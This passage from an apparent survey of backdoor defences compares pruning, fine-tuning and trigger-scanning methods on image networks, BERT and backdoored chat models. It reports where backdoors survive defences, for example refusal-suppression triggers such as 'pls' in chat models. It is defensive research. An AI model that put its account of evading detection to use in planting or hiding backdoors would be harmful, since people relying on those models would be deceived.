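| AdvDoor | 93.97% | 91.46% | 28.83% | 89.22% | 6.13% |
| Bpp | 94.19% | 92.96% | 2.97% | 93.37% | 1.89% |
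| Clean-label | 94.31% | 91.02% | 24.43% | 90.96% | 0.38% |
| Narcissus | 93.58% | 89.76% | 49.18% | 93.19% | 97.82% |
| Adap-blend | 92.74% | 86.48% | 67.73% | 92.49% | 99.62% |
| SSDT | 93.70% | 93.88% | 0.60% | 93.66% | 1.20% |
| DFST | 95.23% | 94.64% | 3.72% | 92.43% | 3.53% |
| DFBA | 88.99% | 88.96% | 9.55% | 88.96% | 9.57% |

ANP brought ASR below 10% for eight of the twelve attacks and CLP for nine. At least one of the two methods did so for every attack except Narcissus, a clean-label attack, and Adap-blend, which is designed to be hard to detect in the network's features. Pruning with one method and then the other might therefore work against more attacks than either alone, though the network would lose accuracy both times. Xu and Koffas did not test this.

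A defender would not notice CLP's failures on Narcissus and Adap-blend, because accuracy fell by less than half a point, as it would after an excellent repair. Nearly every triggered image still received the target label. ANP also failed on these two networks, but it lowered accuracy by 3.8 and 6.3 points. A defender with a few hundred held-out images would probably notice the 6.3-point loss.

ANP or CLP left ASR above 20% on five of the twelve attacks. Pruning by TAC, which requires the trigger, worked on ten of the twelve, so it must have worked on at least three of those five. The failures of ANP and CLP therefore don't show that the prominent channels were missing.

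CLP's result on BadNets is surprising, because BadNets is the simplest attack in the table and Zheng and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.38% after CLP. Here CLP lowered accuracy by four points and still left almost half of the triggered images misclassified. Xu and Koffas used the same kind of attack, but they trained their own networks and used a lower poisoning rate, and such differences can evidently determine whether CLP works.

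Fine-tuning methods were more reliable. FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that did well in the 2024 survey, reduced ASR to below 3% on nine of the twelve attacks and to 24% or less on the other three. Xu and Koffas suggest that fine-tuning does better because it can update every channel, while pruning changes only a few. Fine-Pruning did much worse than in the survey, leaving ASR above 70% on seven attacks. Xu and Koffas did not test ABS.

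Xu and Koffas designed an attack to leave no prominent channels. Its attack success rate was still at least 84% after each of the four pruning defences they tested.

### The backdoor channels do no ordinary work

Fine-Pruning fails when the backdoor shares channels with ordinary classification. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (Veldanda and Garg, 2020) showed that this can depend on training settings unrelated to the trigger, such as the learning rate. In the Fine-Pruning paper, pruning removed the sunglasses backdoor from a face-recognition network. Veldanda and Garg trained a network with the same kind of backdoor but different settings, and clean images also activated its backdoor neurons. Fine-Pruning reduced this network's ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

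Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, found a similar failure in spiking neural networks. A neuron in such a network adds up its input over time and sends a pulse only when the total crosses a threshold. Riaño and colleagues trained these networks on recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness at each pixel. In their clean-label attack, they altered only training recordings that already belonged to the target class, and the trigger was a change in timing.

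The experiments used three datasets, a convolutional network and a small transformer. The defence ranked the neurons in the last spiking layer before the output by how often they fired on 2,000 clean recordings. It then pruned the least active first, about 1% of the layer at a time, until accuracy had fallen by four points. The table shows how far ASR fell, with the standard error over three runs.

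| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST (digits) | 0 points | 0 points |
| DVS-Gesture (hand gestures) | 25 ± 14 points | 0 points |
| CIFAR10-DVS (objects) | 12 ± 11 points | 28 ± 27 points |

The attack success rate didn't change in three of the six cases, and the largest fall was 28 points, with a standard error almost as large. Riaño and colleagues attribute the two largest falls to differences between runs. Pruning would stop at the accuracy limit, as it should, and a defender would see no sign that the backdoor was still there.

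Riaño and colleagues argue that a clean-label attack doesn't edit the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean recordings already use. But ordinary poisoning doesn't edit the weights either, so this doesn't distinguish clean-label attacks from others. It is plausible that the trigger uses the same neurons as clean recordings, because poisoned recordings still contain the real features of the target class, but Riaño and colleagues did not measure which neurons carried the trigger.

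Pruning sometimes removes clean-label backdoors from ordinary image networks. ANP removed the SIG backdoor in Wu and Wang's tests, and CLP removed a clean-label backdoor in Xu and Koffas's. But Narcissus, another clean-label attack, survived both methods. Riaño and colleagues pruned a single layer and skipped the fine-tuning that normally follows in Fine-Pruning. Their result is therefore evidence against pruning by inactivity, and only indirectly against ANP or CLP.

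ANP is likely to have trouble with channels that serve both clean classification and the backdoor, because its clean-loss term discourages pruning them. CLP would prune such a channel if its score were high, and clean accuracy would fall. ABS doesn't need the backdoored neuron to be inactive on clean inputs.

### One trigger works on every input

ABS, which looks for a single pattern that works on every image, depends on this assumption more than ANP or CLP do.

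**Label-specific triggers.** Some triggers work only on images of one victim class. The TrojAI competition included networks with these triggers and networks with universal ones. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, ran ABS on 3,231 networks from the first four rounds, leaving out those with filter triggers. ABS classified 67%, 62%, 71% and 79% of the networks correctly in the four rounds, respectively.

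The last figure is less impressive than it looks because 504 of the 647 networks in the fourth round were clean, according to the EX-RAY results above. A scanner that called every network clean would have been right 78% of the time. ABS had an AUROC of 0.55 in that round, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Shen and colleagues found that ABS failed on one first-round network because the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th in the stimulation test, and ABS builds triggers only for the top ten. Building triggers for 134 neurons would take about 13 times as long at that stage and make ABS more likely to mistake natural patterns for triggers. According to Reese and colleagues, adding EX-RAY to filter out such patterns raised ABS's overall accuracy by 17% to 41%.

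Shen and colleagues' own scanner, K-Arm, classified about 90% of the networks correctly in each round. To cover label-specific triggers, it considers every pair of victim and target classes, or 506 pairs for a 23-class network, after a quick screening removes the unpromising ones. K-Arm also checks the reverse direction, because an injected trigger usually works in only one direction, whereas a small pattern can turn either of two classes that merely look alike into the other.

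ABS can find label-specific backdoors, but the scan may take too long. On 13 ImageNet networks, six with label-specific backdoors and seven clean, ABS classified every network correctly but took about 389,000 seconds, or four and a half days, per network. For universal triggers, it took about 4,900 seconds per network. K-Arm also classified every network correctly in both tests, taking about 4,000 seconds per network for label-specific backdoors and 224 seconds for universal triggers.

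ANP and CLP don't search for a target label, so label-specific triggers affect them less. SSDT's trigger works only on chosen source classes and changes from image to image, yet ANP and CLP reduced the attack's ASR to 0.60% and 1.20%, respectively.

**Input-dependent triggers.** The same SSDT result shows that a changing trigger doesn't stop pruning from working. In Xu and Koffas's tests, ANP and CLP both reduced the ASR of the input-aware backdoor to below 1%. Triggers with no fixed pattern are harder for ABS.

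Shen and colleagues tested a check that doesn't require rebuilding the trigger. They ran clean images through the network and looked for a label whose score ranked in the top quarter on at least 70% of them. They reason that poisoned images still show cats and ships, so training also ties the target label to some ordinary features of those classes. The check found all the networks with input-aware backdoors on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs, and flagged no clean ones. They tested only four backdoored and four clean networks per dataset, but the check takes little compute and uses the same clean images that ABS needs.

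**Several triggers for one label.** The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that ABS cannot handle several triggers aimed at the same label, but reports no test of this. ABS's scoring rule suggests a milder problem. If each trigger has its own neuron that raises the target label on every image, any of those neurons can still rank in the top ten. ABS could then find one trigger and leave the defender unaware of the others.

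Pruning can remove one backdoor and leave another. Veldanda and Garg trained a face-recognition network in which lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses all led to the same label, with ASRs of 92%, 92% and 100%. Fine-Pruning reduced these to 45%, 65% and 95%. In a second network, where each led to a different label, Fine-Pruning removed the sunglasses backdoor completely but left the eyebrow backdoor with an ASR of 82%. A defender who tested the second network after pruning with only a reconstructed sunglasses trigger would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

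**Combined triggers.** Some backdoors need two patterns at once. Suppose the target label trails the top-scoring label by 8, and each pattern activates its own neuron, which adds 5 to the target's score. Both patterns are then needed to flip the label. ABS raises only one neuron at a time. It might flip the label by pushing a neuron to twice the value its pattern produces, but if no input can produce that higher value, the trigger search fails and ABS classifies the neuron as harmless. ABS could still succeed if a later neuron responds to the pair.

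Veldanda and Garg tested a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor required both a yellow triangle and a red square. ABS failed to detect it. Fine-Pruning left ASR at 99.62%, and Neural Cleanse left it at 99.82% even when given the target label. Veldanda and Garg could not run the released ABS program on any of their other networks.

*BadBone* (2026) reports a backdoor that activates only when an image contains both a trigger and a visual prompt, a set of trained pixels that a user adds to every image to adapt a finished network to a new task. ABS and Neural Cleanse classified all six backdoored networks as clean. The paper attributes this to the backdoor needing both the trigger and the prompt. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the detectors examined the networks with the prompt already in place, so only the trigger was missing.

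Two other causes may have contributed. ABS requires a single target label, which three of the six backdoors lacked. The networks were also larger than the CIFAR-10 models for which Liu released ABS, so the program may not have handled them properly.

CLP removed the backdoor from the one *BadBone* network the researchers tried it on, a ResNet-18, but accuracy on the new task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. A defender would notice such a loss even with 50 test images. The paper reports no test of ANP.

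### The network is convolutional with batch normalisation

CLP can have trouble even on a newer convolutional network. Xu and Koffas ran it on InceptionNeXt, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and ASR stayed above 60% for six of eight attacks. CLP left ASR at 99.78% for WaNet and 64.86% for BadNets, where it also lowered accuracy by ten points.

On a ResNet-18 trained on German traffic signs, CLP reduced ASR to below 20% for six of the same eight attacks. The two tests differ in architecture, image size and number of classes, so the cause of CLP's failure on InceptionNeXt isn't clear. CLP's good results on ResNets may not carry over to other architectures.

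**Vision transformers.** ANP and CLP don't readily apply to standard vision transformers. Riaño and colleagues' results on a spiking transformer are some evidence that pruning works poorly in this kind of network, since ASR didn't fall at all on two of the three datasets. But that network has only 0.48 million parameters, and their defence was neither ANP nor CLP.

**BERT.** In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) pruned attention heads in BERT, an older transformer language model, to remove backdoors. Attention heads are small units that each determine which other words matter for interpreting a given word. The task, SST-2, was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One backdoor was triggered by an unusual sentence structure and the other by a style of writing, such as that of the Bible.

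Chapagain and colleagues tried six ways to choose which heads to remove. The gradient-based version measures how much the loss on clean data depends on each head and removes the least important heads first. It stops before validation accuracy falls below 85%, then fine-tunes the pruned model on clean data. The table gives the label flip rate, the share of negative sentences the model classifies as positive when the trigger is present.

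| Treatment | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Best of the six pruning methods | 31.71% | 28.11% |

Pruning did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate gave almost the same improvement. The best pruning method depended on the trigger. The gradient-based method worked best against the sentence-structure trigger but did worse than fine-tuning at the higher learning rate against the style trigger. Choosing heads to prune by reinforcement learning worked best against the style trigger but left a flip rate of 35.54% on sentence structure, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use.

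Accuracy on clean sentences stayed near 92% throughout, so the defender would have no sign that more than a quarter of triggered negative sentences were still misclassified. The defender also had over 60,000 clean training sentences, far more than ANP needs.

**Larger language models.** *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of about 800 backdoored chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some, a trigger such as the word "pls" makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise decline. In others, the trigger makes the model's replies strongly negative in tone.

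The experiments tested five pruning strategies: removing attention heads, feed-forward (MLP) layers, the smallest weights across the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. Each strategy was tested with 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% of the relevant heads, layers or weights removed. The measure of general ability was MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

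For the refusal-suppression backdoor, removing half the attention heads cut ASR from about 21% to about 10%, removing half the MLP layers cut it to about 7%, and removing half the weights across the whole model cut it to about 2%. For the sentiment backdoor, removing half the heads or layers cut ASR only from 46% to about 26%, and removing 90% raised it to between 61% and 81%.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusal suppression occupies a smaller circuit than general ability does, while the sentiment backdoor is at least as spread out as general ability. Even where pruning worked, it was a poor repair because it damaged the model enough for any user to notice. Pruning half the heads or layers lowered the MMLU score from about 0.58 to about 0.44, and pruning half of all weights lowered it to about 0.30, close to guessing.

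The damage also makes the ASR figures hard to interpret. A refusal attack counts as successful only if the model writes a coherent harmful answer, so a badly damaged model will score low whether or not the backdoor survives. Damage can also raise the ASR if a judge reads broken text as negative, which could explain some of the rise at 90%, where the MMLU score was no better than chance. Pruning a clean model trained by the same recipe without the poison would show how much of each change comes from damage alone. Hughes and colleagues trained clean controls but report pruning results only for the backdoored models.

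A search that resembles the last step of ABS worked better. It inserted the real trigger and about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

This shows that a defender could often recognise the trigger among the candidates, but not that they would think to include it, especially if it were a phrase. Many random tokens also produced the backdoor behaviour in some models. On Llama-3.1-8B with a refusal backdoor, non-trigger tokens had a median ASR of 53%, so a high score alone doesn't identify a planted trigger.
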